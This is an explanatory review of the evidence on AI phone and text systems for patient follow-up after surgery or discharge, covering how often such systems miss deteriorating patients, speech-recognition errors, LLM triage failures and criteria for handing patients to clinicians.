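Few studies of automated follow-up measure missed patients. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Surgical Care* (Hall, Perrotta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies with 6,619 patients. Most of the systems used text. Only two studies reported sensitivity for detecting problems. One was the British Dora study. In the other, a chatbot that monitored symptoms after surgery missed 25% of complications. The review excluded systems whose main role was diagnosis or decision-making, so it may have left out relevant work.

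A voice system at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing reached orthopaedic patients about as often as staff did. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients* (Bian, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) compared 270 patients whom the AI phoned in April and May 2019 with 2,656 whom staff had phoned over the previous year. The hospital's orthopaedic department developed the system and ran the study.

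These calls were closer to a satisfaction survey than to triage. In the sample call in Bian and colleagues' paper, the system asks the patient for three scores for the ward and its nurses, then for complaints about the stay and any other questions. A patient with a leaking wound would have had to mention it without being asked about it.

Medical matters made up 10.7% of the feedback that the AI collected and 87% of the feedback that staff recorded. That is about 1.1% of all patients called by the AI and 2.2% of those called by staff. The AI's figure comes from only about three patients, so the difference could be chance. Staff also tended to write down only the questions they could not answer themselves, which were usually medical. Bian and colleagues suggest that patients may also talk more openly to a person. They did not check which patients had complications, so the study cannot show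 whether the AI or the staff missed more complications.

The two randomised trials available here tested AI calls only as one part of a larger programme. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ba, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,100 patients leaving a Beijing hospital to usual care alone or usual care plus a smartphone system that the team had developed. The system tracked risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure, and used AI voice calls as reminders. After three months, patients who had the system had slightly lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, by 3.2 mg/dL, and 45% of them had reached their blood-pressure target, compared with 35% under usual care alone.

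The trial counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular readmissions. Fourteen patients in the group with the system and 12 in the other group had such an event, too few to tell whether the system made a difference. Ba and colleagues did not examine whether the AI had spoken to any of these patients beforehand and missed a warning sign, and they did not design the calls to find warning signs.

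Only 2,720 of the 5,498 AI calls attempted in the trial (49.5%) connected. The Beijing orthopaedic system reached 92% of patients, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the trial's counts calls rather than patients. A patient who answers on the second attempt has been reached, even though only half of the calls to them connected.

*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a follow-up caller. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The researchers planned seven automated contacts over six months with patients recruited through a Sydney hospital's cardiology services. The calls covered general health, symptoms and medication. A worrying answer triggered an alert, and a researcher rang the patient within 24 to 48 hours and arranged clinical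 care if necessary.

The trial stopped recruiting early because another company bought the supplier of the calls. It enrolled 103 patients instead of the planned 385, and assigned 82 of them to the AI programme. The researchers moved the remaining contacts to online surveys. They could not obtain details of how the supplier's AI models worked. They found no significant difference between the groups in quality of life, emergency visits or hospital stays. In the AI group, 3% of patients reported a stroke or heart attack, compared with none in the much smaller control group. The trial did not measure whether the calls missed patients who were deteriorating.

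Patients completed 226 of the 338 AI calls (67%), meaning they answered at least half of the questions. Incomplete calls matter for safety because accuracy studies usually leave them out. If only 67% of patients complete a call, a caller that catches 94% of the deteriorating patients among them will catch about 63% of all the deteriorating patients on its list, assuming those who don't complete the call are no sicker than the rest. The share would be lower if they are sicker, which may well be the case, since someone who feels very ill or is already in hospital is less likely to answer. Trivedi and colleagues sent patients an online survey after three failed attempts.

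A study of blood-pressure calls in the United States also lost patients at each stage. HealthDay's *Voice Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* (2025) reports that the programme, which included AI voice agents, reached 85% of 2,000 patients in ten weeks, and that 67% of those reached completed the call. The programme aimed to collect readings that would improve a Medicare quality rating, which rose from one star to four. One of the researchers worked for Guidehealth, a company in Dallas. HealthDay does not compare the programme with calls by clinicians or report how many dangerous readings, if any, the AI failed to pass on.

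*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) measured how often a clinical voice agent missed frustrated remarks. Across 30 calls, five AI models working only from the transcript each caught three or four of the 39 one-word replies that human listeners had marked as frustrated. This casts doubt on whether a transcript is enough to judge how a patient is feeling. We can't infer from it how many deteriorating patients such a system would miss, because patients may be frustrated when they are well or sound calm when they are very ill.

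Researchers can follow patients after the call, as they have done for calls by nurses. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a quasi-randomised trial, reports strong evidence that follow-up calls reduce patients' later use of hospitals. A similar trial of an AI caller would be valuable, but it would also need to examine the patients the AI had cleared, because emergency visits can fall either when calls lead to earlier treatment or when they reassure people who should have gone to hospital.

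## What do the safety figures from millions of AI calls show?

The two Dora studies covered about 300 patients, while Hippocratic AI has used its system, Polaris, in more than ten million live calls. That ought to be enough calls to measure how often an AI caller misses a seriously ill patient. In the company's 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues report that 99.9% of connected calls contained no clinical error and that the error rate for hand-offs was 0.07%. Neither figure is a miss rate, because both appear to divide the errors by all calls, and in most calls the patient did not need a clinician.

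### How Polaris decides on a hand-off

The company built the conversation model for Polaris 4, the version in the 2026 paper, by removing about a quarter of Meta's publicly released Llama 3.1 405B and retraining the rest. The smaller model typically starts answering in about 400 milliseconds. Many stronger models take several seconds, which is too slow for a phone call.

The more than thirty supervisor models watch for overdoses and decide on hand-offs. They also identify the medicines a patient mentions, check test results and vital signs, and look for over-the-counter drugs that the patient's condition rules out. Some supervisors guide the conversation model as it talks, while slower ones can make it pause before a sensitive action. Mukherjee (2025) writes in *Polaris 4*, the company's launch post, that when a patient mentions a symptom or sounds distressed, Polaris asks a series of follow-up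 questions before it continues or transfers the call to a nurse.

The argument for this design is that a single model has trouble attending to all of a long conversation, so it may overlook something the patient said earlier. Mukherjee and colleagues report a hand-off error rate of 0.07% for the full system, compared with 7.4% for the conversation model alone and 15.0% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They say the rates come from audits of live calls, but they don't explain how they scored GPT-4o or the conversation model alone on calls that the full system had presumably made.

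### From simulated patients to live calls

To test the first version of Polaris in 2024, the company recruited more than 1,100 American nurses and 130 physicians to pose as patients and rate the conversations. They rated Polaris about as highly as human nurses overall, including on medical safety.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the company's much larger repeat of the exercise, which involved 306,965 test conversations with 6,527 clinicians. The clinicians played patients and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own nurses reviewed the flags and graded their severity, and physicians decided the complex cases. In the last version the company tested this way, 99.58% of the advice was correct and 0.08% could have caused minor harm.

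Like the clinician who acted out scripts for Dora, these testers probably spoke more clearly than most patients do. The paper also doesn't report how many simulated patients needed a hand-off, so we can't calculate how many of them Polaris missed.

Hippocratic AI has also changed the scores of older versions. In November 2024, it reported that Polaris 2.0 was 99.02% correct. Four months later, its *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* gave 98.75% for the same version. That page gives Polaris 1.0 a score of 96.79%, but the 2026 paper gives 93.23%, which more than doubles that version's error rate. The company may have rescored the old calls by stricter rules, but neither document gives a reason.

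The 2026 paper adds evidence from real patients. Reviewers go back over transcripts, hand-off logs and incident reports, and automated raters score every call.

### What the 99.9% covers

Mukherjee and colleagues present 99.9% as a result for all connected calls and compare it with 99.38% for Polaris 3.0. The older score probably comes from test calls, because Hippocratic AI published it when it launched Polaris 3.0, before patients could have used the system much. The company's web page *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* shows 99.90% for Polaris 6.0 beside a count of 775,000 test calls by clinicians, so that figure may come from test calls too.

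Polaris 4.0 and 6.0 have the same scores, to two decimal places, in every category from correct advice to death. Either the system stopped improving on this measure after version 4, or the measure is too coarse to show an improvement.

The company also compares Polaris with human clinicians, who gave correct advice 81.16% of the time. The paper describes the clinicians' work only as "equivalent tasks" and does not report how many took part. Polaris 1.0 made fewer errors overall than the clinicians, but a few of its errors could have caused severe harm, while none of theirs could have. This may be because the human sample was too small to contain rare, serious errors.

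The 99.9% "no error" figure also seems to leave out some errors, presumably mishearings that did not lead to wrong advice. For the newest version, Polaris 6 Ultra, clinicians reviewed 2,778 live calls. Jasmine Pennic reports that misheard medicines or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls. Even the lower rate is twice the 0.1% of calls that supposedly contain any error.

American nurses and physicians judged the errors, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not describe any review by clinicians independent of the company's programme. They also do not report how many live calls the reviewers checked for clinical errors, or how those calls were chosen. They give much more detail about how well Polaris fills in forms. Human experts rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls. In one period, 0.117% of the fields needed correction, but 0.58% of the calls contained at least one such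 field, so the error rate was about five times as high when counted by call.

Reviewers graded all of Polaris 4's hand-off errors as "no harm", but the paper does not report whether anyone checked what happened to the patients afterwards. Harm is difficult to judge from the call alone. For example, if a patient mentioned calf pain after an operation and Polaris did not hand them off, the transcript would not show whether a blood clot reached the patient's lungs two days later.

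### How many missed patients fit a 0.07% error rate

Polaris 4 handed off 0.77% of connected calls, counting both immediate transfers and cases for a person to review within 24 hours. If the 0.07% hand-off error rate is also a share of connected calls, then 10,000 connected calls would include 77 hand-offs and 7 hand-off errors.

If all 7 errors were missed patients and all 77 hand-offs were necessary, 84 patients needed a clinician and Polaris missed 8% of them. If all 7 errors were unnecessary hand-offs, it missed nobody. But the company may not count unnecessary hand-offs as errors. If it doesn't, and half of the 77 hand-offs were unnecessary, Polaris missed 7 of about 45 patients who needed a clinician, or roughly 15%.

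Unnecessary hand-offs do not seem to count as hand-off errors, judging by the figures for the previous version, Polaris 3. It made 340 hand-offs and 32 hand-off errors per 10,000 calls. The company says hand-offs fell from 340 to 77 because Polaris 4 makes fewer unnecessary ones. If that explains the whole fall, Polaris 3 made at least 263 unnecessary hand-offs per 10,000 calls, far more than its 32 errors. Polaris 4's 7 errors would then be mostly or entirely missed patients, and its miss rate would be around 8% or higher.

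A miss rate of 8% would still be lower than that of people doing telephone triage, who miss about a quarter of seriously ill patients. But Polaris, like Dora, was judged against an easier standard, because its reviewers could find only the misses they recognised from the call and its records.

### Three explanations for the fall in hand-offs

Between June and August 2025, hand-offs fell from 3.40% to 0.77% of connected calls, and immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the drop to better supervisor models, whose more targeted questions avoid needless transfers. In the launch post, Mukherjee writes that Polaris 4 hands off only patients who need a clinician's immediate attention.

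A fall in hand-offs alone can't show this. The table uses the company's hand-off rates for 100,000 calls, but the other numbers are invented, including the 600 patients assumed to have needed a clinician in each month.

| | Hand-offs | Necessary | Unnecessary | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 3,400 | 570 | 2,830 | 30 |
| August, if false alarms fell | 770 | 570 | 200 | 30 |
| August, if misses also rose | 770 | 300 | 470 | 300 |

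Both versions of August have the same hand-off rate, but in the last row the caller misses half of the patients who need a clinician. Staff would notice the lighter workload in either version, but not the extra 270 missed patients, because the caller never hands those patients to them.

The company's rate of hand-off errors fell from 0.32% to 0.07% as hand-offs fell, which is some evidence against the last row. The strength of this evidence depends on which calls the reviewers checked. If they mostly examined hand-offs and reported incidents, they would have found few of the 300.

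A change in the kinds of calls could also explain the fall. Hand-offs became 4.4 times rarer, immediate transfers 4.7 times and hand-off errors 4.6 times, and both versions made about one error per eleven hand-offs. The same pattern would appear if the system had not improved and the company had added several times as many calls in which nobody was ill. A real improvement could also produce it. Errors with test results and vital signs fell twelvefold, which is more than the extra calls would explain. To separate the explanations, the company would need to publish the rates for each type of call.

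### How appointment calls lower the error rate

The deployment at WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, shows how varied the calls are. Polaris held nearly two million conversations there in 13 months. It first answered primary care callers' questions about opening hours, directions and parking, and later booked appointments. It also called patients to tell them their mammograms were normal.

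An AI caller has few chances to miss an emergency when it gives directions to a car park, so including such calls can lower the overall error rate without making patients with symptoms any safer. For example, if a company makes 100,000 calls about symptoms and 70 of them contain a hand-off error, the error rate is 0.07%. Adding 900,000 calls about parking with no such errors lowers the rate to 0.007%.

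Mukherjee and colleagues report that patients mention a symptom in 2.74% of scheduling calls. One caller described several falls, a blow to the head and severe weakness, and Polaris transferred her to a staff member instead of booking a routine visit. In 100,000 scheduling calls, about 2,740 patients would mention a symptom. If the 0.07% error rate applied to these calls, there would be 70 errors. If all 70 involved patients with symptoms, the error rate among those patients would be 2.6%. The rate among patients who needed a clinician would be higher, because many symptoms are minor.

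Calls that end early have a similar effect. Polaris reached 5,019 patients with mammogram results, but only 2,734 completed the conversation. The other 2,285 calls still count as connected, although some may have ended before the patient could mention a problem.

The company's newer test set avoids some of this dilution. For Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, three nurses labelled each of 3,400 call transcripts covering eight categories of clinical problem, such as neurological symptoms and wounds. A senior clinician settled the cases where the nurses disagreed too much. Polaris 5.0 made the correct hand-off decision in 99.75% of the transcripts (95% confidence interval 99.54% to 99.87%), which means eight or nine errors.

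That is an error rate of 0.25%, more than three times the rate for Polaris 4 on live calls. The newer version isn't necessarily worse, since transcripts about clinical problems offer more opportunities for error than calls about parking. The company does not state how many of the 3,400 patients needed a hand-off, so we can't calculate sensitivity.

On its product page, Hippocratic AI compares the 99.75% with 95.56% for Polaris 4.0. The benchmark lists Polaris 4.0 only as a conversation model without supervisors, so the company is probably not comparing two complete systems. For the same reason, we can't use the 95.56% to check the 0.07% error rate from live calls.

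### The company's case and the outside evidence

Hippocratic AI argues that medical exam questions are a poor test for an AI caller, because real patients mumble, answer indirectly and change the subject. It therefore has clinicians grade what the system tells them during a call. This is sensible, and few developers have tested a medical AI in so many conversations. The company's *Built For Trust* also claims that more than 200 million live interactions confirm the results of its simulated tests. But to confirm the hand-off results, the company would have to measure the share of ill patients missed in both simulated and live calls, and it has published that share for neither.

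The company is also right that unnecessary hand-offs have a downside. At the June rate, a million calls would lead to 34,000 hand-offs to staff, compared with 7,700 at the August rate. If staff can't keep up, the patients who most need a clinician may have to wait behind patients who don't need one.

Health systems add their own checks. Advocate Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI system before deployment, according to a white paper from Hippocratic AI (2026), published with the trade outlet Becker's Healthcare. Clinicians and nurses designed and tested the group's AI callers, including the hand-off protocols. In testing, the callers connected patients to a suicide crisis line in under 30 seconds. This result is useful evidence of how quickly the callers hand off a patient, but it doesn't show how often they recognise that a patient is suicidal.

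All of the Polaris figures here come from the company. Outside commentary is mostly about what evidence hospitals should demand. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) argues that good average performance should not make up for a critical failure. In a hypothetical follow-up call in Somali after an operation, one missed red flag is enough to prevent deployment. Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal, and a hospital that applied it literally might reject every AI caller and every human nurse. But it would require developers to report critical failures separately instead of including them only in an average such as 99.9%.

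ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has expanded its reporting network to collect reports of AI errors from many hospitals because so little data exists (Fred Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Voluntary reports could reveal dangers that a single hospital would overlook, but people can only report errors they notice.

Other companies also use call volume as evidence of experience. When Infinitus (2026) launched a feature that detects clinical risks during calls, it cited more than 100 million minutes of conversation. A total in minutes is even harder to interpret than a total in calls, because it doesn't show how many patients the system spoke to or how many of them were ill.

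*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an evaluation at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, that went further in checking what happened to patients. It tested an AI system that advises clinicians, not one that phones patients. Eight days after each visit, staff phoned eligible patients who had consented and asked how they were. The researchers compared the answers of patients whose clinicians had used the AI with those of patients whose clinicians had not. They also reviewed staff safety reports to see whether the AI's alerts might have caused harm, failed to prevent it, or given a warning that the clinician missed or ignored.

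## Why does an AI caller miss a patient who is getting worse?

An AI caller can flag a deteriorating patient only if the patient completes the call, has noticed a symptom and hears a question that prompts them to mention it. The software then has to understand the answer and rate it as serious enough to refer to a clinician. If each of these five steps failed for one patient in ten, the AI caller would flag only about 59 of every 100 deteriorating patients. A study that compared the software's decisions with those of a clinician hearing the same calls would report a sensitivity of about 81%, because it would test only the last two steps.

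### Problems the patient cannot feel

Three of the Dutch patients Dora cleared four weeks after surgery had inflammatory cells inside the eye, and one of them also had a remaining fragment of the old lens. None had symptoms. The clinic found the problems with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, and treated all three patients with steroid drops. The clinician who listened to the recorded calls had not detected them either.

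Wanten and colleagues report that five of the British patients whom both Dora and the ophthalmologist cleared turned out to have inflammatory cells, and three had swelling at the centre of the retina. These patients had no symptoms, or mild ones that they did not mention on the call.

Some of these misses may matter little, because mild inflammation can settle without treatment. Wanten and colleagues cite trials in which 2.7% to 3.8% of patients on a placebo developed this kind of retinal swelling within three months, compared with 1.4% to 3.8% of patients on steroids. The lens fragment is more worrying because it can lead to chronic inflammation or glaucoma.

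Better speech recognition would not have helped any of these patients. A caller can sometimes ask for a measurement instead of asking about symptoms, as the American blood-pressure programme did, but patients cannot check for inflammatory cells at home.

### Questions that do not fit the problem

At the clinic, a fourth Dutch patient reported double vision, which is not one of the five symptoms Dora asks about. The cause was in the eye that had not had the cataract operation. A short list of questions suits the expected complications of one operation, but patients can have other problems.

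An AI caller can also miss a problem when it asks about the right symptom but words the question badly. Dora R1, the version in the British study, asked a yes-or-no question about vision. It identified 8 of the 12 vision problems that the ophthalmologists heard, a sensitivity of 67% (95% confidence interval 35% to 90%). After analysing the transcripts, Meinert and colleagues concluded that the yes-or-no format may have made it hard for patients to describe subtle symptoms. For example, a patient whose sight is better than before the operation but blurs every evening could honestly answer yes or no.

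Dora's cautious design gave little protection here. The software flags unclear answers, but a patient who settles on "no" has answered clearly, even though the question was poor. In all four errors on this question, Dora missed a vision problem that the ophthalmologist heard.

In interviews, one patient said that closed questions "will only get a certain answer". Patients also said they kept their answers simple to avoid confusing Dora, which may leave out detail a clinician would want. The later Dutch version did better on vision. One week after surgery, it detected all nine problems that the clinician heard on the recordings, but wrongly reported a problem in six other patients.

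### How asking again can erase a true answer

Some patients give mixed answers such as "no, yes", perhaps because they deny a symptom and then remember an exception. Dora R1 often misread these answers, and Meinert and colleagues list them among the main reasons it disagreed with the ophthalmologists. Most of these disagreements led to an unnecessary callback, not a missed patient.

In the Dutch study, repeating a question made the record less accurate. One week after surgery, two patients told Dora-NL1 they had new floaters, but it failed to capture their answers. When it asked again, both said no, and it recorded that they had no floaters. The clinician who listened to the recordings counted six patients with new floaters, so this error affected a third of them.

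Wanten and colleagues don't explain why the two patients changed their answers. In ordinary conversation, people often repeat a question because the first answer surprised them, so a patient may take the repetition as a hint that the answer was wrong. Another may decide that a few specks are not worth describing twice. Either way, the software acts on the second answer and ignores the first.

An AI caller probably repeats its question more often to patients who have a symptom, because "no" is easier to classify than a description of something like a cobweb against a bright sky. Suppose the software can't classify 20% of such descriptions and 2% of denials, and a quarter of patients change their answer when they hear the question again. It would then lose 5% of the true reports, and 0.5% of the denials would become false reports.

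Neither of the two Dutch errors led to a missed patient, because Dora-NL1 flagged everyone the listening clinician wanted reviewed that week. But if floaters had been a patient's only warning sign, the written report would have shown a clear "no", and only someone who played the recording would have found the earlier "yes".

### Transcription errors that change the meaning

About 59% of patients' turns in more than 2,000 Dora calls were one or two words long, according to *Does the Voice Matter?*, a study by Ufonia and university researchers. In an answer that short, one wrongly transcribed word can reverse the meaning, with few other words to reveal the mistake. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech recognition was especially error-prone on brief replies such as "Mmm" and "Okay" in phone and video calls.

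Speech recognition errors add up over many replies. Mukherjee and colleagues report that standard speech recognition got 2.4% of single-word replies wrong, and that Hippocratic AI's second check cut the error rate to 0.2%. If a patient gives 20 such replies and the errors are independent, the second check would reduce the chance of at least one error from 38% to about 4%.

Among similar-sounding words, the check picks the one that best fits the conversation. This should help when "five" is transcribed as "fine". It could be less reliable when a patient who has denied every other symptom says yes to chest pain, because the true answer is then unexpected.

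Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number the person said. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), some of them from Ufonia, tested in *WER is Unaware* whether this rate reflects clinical danger. Two ophthalmologists rated 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' remarks, 123 from real Dora calls and the rest from mock primary-care consultations.

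In one mock consultation, a doctor asked a breathless patient about swollen lips and a closing throat, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient's "not throat" was transcribed as "not so", leaving it unclear what the patient had denied. The word error rate for the reply was only 12%, but clinicians rated the error as significant. In another consultation, "been feeling fine" was transcribed as "it's sitting fine". The error rate was higher, at 33%, but the meaning did not change.

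Across the whole set, word error rate and the other standard measures corresponded poorly with the clinicians' ratings. Ellis and colleagues then optimised instructions for a language model to judge the errors, and the model matched the clinicians' agreed ratings in 45 of 50 test cases. The study doesn't show how often dangerous errors occur in Dora calls, because the team deliberately left out remarks that the software had transcribed correctly.

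Even a perfect transcript omits the patient's tone. *Does the Voice Matter?* describes two patients who both answered "Some of the time", one audibly frustrated and the other not. One AI model, given the audio and told to listen to how patients spoke, identified 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word replies, while models given transcripts identified three or four. With a more general instruction, the same model identified only four from the audio. A caller that works only from a transcript would also miss the sound of breathlessness.

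### Which patients the software mishears most

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognition systems on recordings altered to imitate phone lines and poor audio. The table shows the average error rates for conversational speech.

| Language | Original recording | Simulated landline or internet call | Simulated older mobile call |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.9% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
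| Chinese | 14.6% | 16.9% | 25.0% |
| Japanese | 19.7% | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Korean | 19.5% | 24.8% | 47.6% |

The English figures are error rates for words and the others are for characters, so the rows are not directly comparable. But the phone line affected the error rate much less in English than in Korean, where it more than doubled on the simulated mobile call. A hospital can't assume that a system that handles English calls well will do the same in another language.

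The same systems had an error rate of 4.1% on clean recordings of people reading English aloud, about a fifth of the rate for conversation. Tests with scripted patients may therefore make an AI caller look better than it is.

Some of the errors were words nobody said. When Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise into conversations, the average error rate rose to 88% in English and above 100% in Japanese and Korean. A rate above 100% is possible only if the systems add words. They also tended to invent plausible endings for sentences that stopped midway. In a follow-up call, they could turn "I had no pain until" into a complete denial of pain.

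Age and cognition can also affect how well software recognises a patient's speech. The average age in the two Dora studies was 74 in Britain and 72 in the Netherlands. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which older adults read out commands for a voice assistant. The software had a word error rate of 22% for those with normal cognition and 27% for those with mild cognitive impairment.

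The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) finds evidence on language, accent and age separately, but little on patients affected by more than one, such as an 80-year-old with a strong regional accent. It also reports that software makes many errors on important words when patients switch between languages, even if its overall accuracy looks acceptable. An average error rate can therefore hide the patients for whom the software makes the most errors.

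### Symptoms that a language model underrates

A language model that makes the triage decision itself can recognise a warning sign and still undertriage the patient.

An independent test found this problem in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and had it choose one of four levels of urgency. The test included no speech or phone calls. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

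Twenty-eight of the 33 errors involved an asthma attack. In one response, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the fact that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring. It made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but does worse when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. This is a concern for follow-up calls, in which an AI caller often has to detect a gradual change.

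Reassuring context also affected the ratings. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13% of responses when friends or family played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. In another case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line message in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 responses when the case also included normal test results.

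The rate of missed emergencies is less certain than it looks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that all 64 emergency responses came from four cases covering two illnesses, asthma and a diabetic emergency. They gave one version of each case to six other models. With the original instructions, the models undertriaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models undertriaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

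Much of the difference came from how the AI judges categorized the models' advice. For the diabetic emergency, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar, see someone that day and go to an emergency department if the reading was high. The judges scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours, although a physician who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it would have done better.

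An AI caller has an advantage over a model in these tests because it can wait for the blood-sugar reading before deciding. But it also has to turn its advice into a category, which the hospital's software uses to determine whether to hand the patient off. If the call ends before the patient has taken the reading, the caller could report "go to hospital if it is high" as a routine review.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested later models on respiratory questions, also in text. It found undertriage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. Each model missed warning signs more often than it undertriaged, in 6, 11 and 16 responses respectively. Some of the undertriage may therefore have come from overlooking a symptom rather than underrating one the model had noticed.

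Written cases are probably easier than real calls. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 12 openly available clinical models were about ten percentage points less accurate when researchers retold the same cases in a patient's voice. Having the model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary halved the drop in accuracy, but the summaries often contained invented details. Speech adds difficulty. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of non-medical tasks, the best voice system succeeded in 51% of tasks with studio-quality audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking.

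### Patients who never get as far as the questions

Three of the seven incomplete calls in the British study ended during the identity check, before Dora asked about any symptoms, and two more ended during the symptom questions. The accuracy of the triage decision made no difference for these patients or for the recruits who never answered the phone.

*Does the Voice Matter?* notes that frustrated patients may also hang up or give shorter answers before they mention something important. Trust matters too, and participants in Sevgi and colleagues' focus group of seven Turkish speakers in London wanted advance notice of a call and a way to verify who was calling. They also wanted Dora to speak slowly and cope with regional dialects.

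Both Dora studies excluded people with significant hearing or cognitive problems and those who did not speak the language of the call. A hospital that leaves these patients off its call list avoids many misunderstandings, but the caller then cannot detect when they get worse.

### How people's mistakes on the phone differ

Human callers share some of these limits. The interviewers in Tanzania missed all three of the deeper wound infections after caesarean sections, and clinicians on the phone, like Dora, can't see into an eye. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of calls handled by people. The difficulties included not seeing the patient, communication barriers and speaking to someone who had rung on the patient's behalf.

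People also make mistakes for reasons that don't apply to software. When queues grow, operators may talk faster and more mechanically and decide on little information, and they can communicate worse on long or night shifts. One Dora patient said the call gave them time to think without worrying that a doctor was busy. A scripted caller asks every question on its list, whereas the Dutch triagists in the simulation study skipped most of the obligatory ones.

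A person can usually learn more from an unclear answer than an AI caller can. A nurse who hears "no, yes" can ask what the patient means, and one who hears a strained voice can ask about breathing. But nurses don't always use what they hear, as in the Copenhagen call from the woman with audibly laboured breathing. Human interpreters can lose information too. Several people in the Turkish focus group felt that interpreters had left out important clinical details.

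Human errors also vary widely from one clinician to the next, as the English study of NHS 111 calls found, so a patient's risk depends partly on who answers. By contrast, a poorly worded question about vision in an AI caller's script reaches every patient on the list and can cause the same kind of miss at every hospital that uses the software. Once someone discovers the problem, the company can correct the question for every hospital at once.

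## What should make an AI caller hand off to a clinician?

An AI caller needs a list of situations in which it must hand the patient to a clinician. Besides symptoms, the list should include when the caller can't understand the patient, when the patient asks for a person, and when the call ends too early. Some of the examples below come from systems that text with patients instead of phoning them.

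### Symptoms that need a clinician

A red flag alone should trigger a hand-off, because further questions could delay urgent treatment. Healink, a Chinese text system for follow-up after discharge, applies this rule to chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) and suicidal thoughts. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that messages about these go straight to a clinician, and no language model writes a reply.

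Many other symptoms are normal after an operation unless they are severe enough, so the protocol has to define that threshold. In Imperial College London's *A clinical investigation of an autonomous phone conversational agent* (2021), the protocol for a British trial of Dora, a mild gritty sensation counts as eye pain that is present but not clinically significant, while deep, persistent pain counts as significant.

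A symptom can also get worse while staying below the set level at every call. Pain that rises from 2 to 4 out of 10 over three days may matter more than pain that stays at 5. *Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care* (Jing, Ye and Liu, 2026) describes a system for chemotherapy patients in Qingdao, China, that takes some account of time. It alerts nurses when a symptom is severe, has lasted too long or occurs in a worrying combination.

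### Problems in the conversation

If an answer is still unclear after several attempts, the call hasn't established whether the patient has the symptom. Repeating the question may only annoy the patient, so Dora stops after two further attempts and treats the symptom as unresolved.

An AI caller should also hand off when a patient asks a question it isn't allowed to answer, because patients often report a problem by asking whether it is normal. *A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French and colleagues, 2025) describes a text service for new mothers at the University of Pennsylvania. Swollen legs are common after birth but can also be a sign of a blood clot, so the service responds to a question about them with triage questions instead of reassurance. If it can't answer a question about the baby, it gives the parent the phone number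 of the baby's doctor, which is safety-netting rather than a hand-off.

Patients who ask for a person may have a concern they don't want to discuss with a machine. The Pennsylvania service told mothers to text "TEXT ME" if it had not dealt with their concern, and this message alerted the clinical team. An AI caller should also recognise ordinary requests such as "can I speak to a nurse?", since few patients will remember a code phrase during a call.

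Confusion can be a symptom of infection or stroke, and it makes the patient's other answers unreliable. The Imperial protocol therefore let the supervising clinician interrupt if a patient struggled to interact with Dora. To detect emotional distress, the Pennsylvania service sent every mother a standard ten-question depression screen at least three times in six weeks. Only 44% completed it even once, so a caller also has to respond to distress that a patient mentions at other times. Any mention of self-harm should trigger a handoff, even if other information about the patient is reassuring. When researchers tested ChatGPT Health, its crisis-line message disappeared after they added normal test results to the case.

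A carer may notice drowsiness or confusion that the patient can't describe, and someone else always has to report a baby's symptoms. Healink, however, ends the conversation if a question seems to be about someone other than the registered patient, which protects privacy and prevents mix-ups. A similar check in an AI caller could wrongly cut off a daughter who takes her father's phone and says "Dad isn't himself today".

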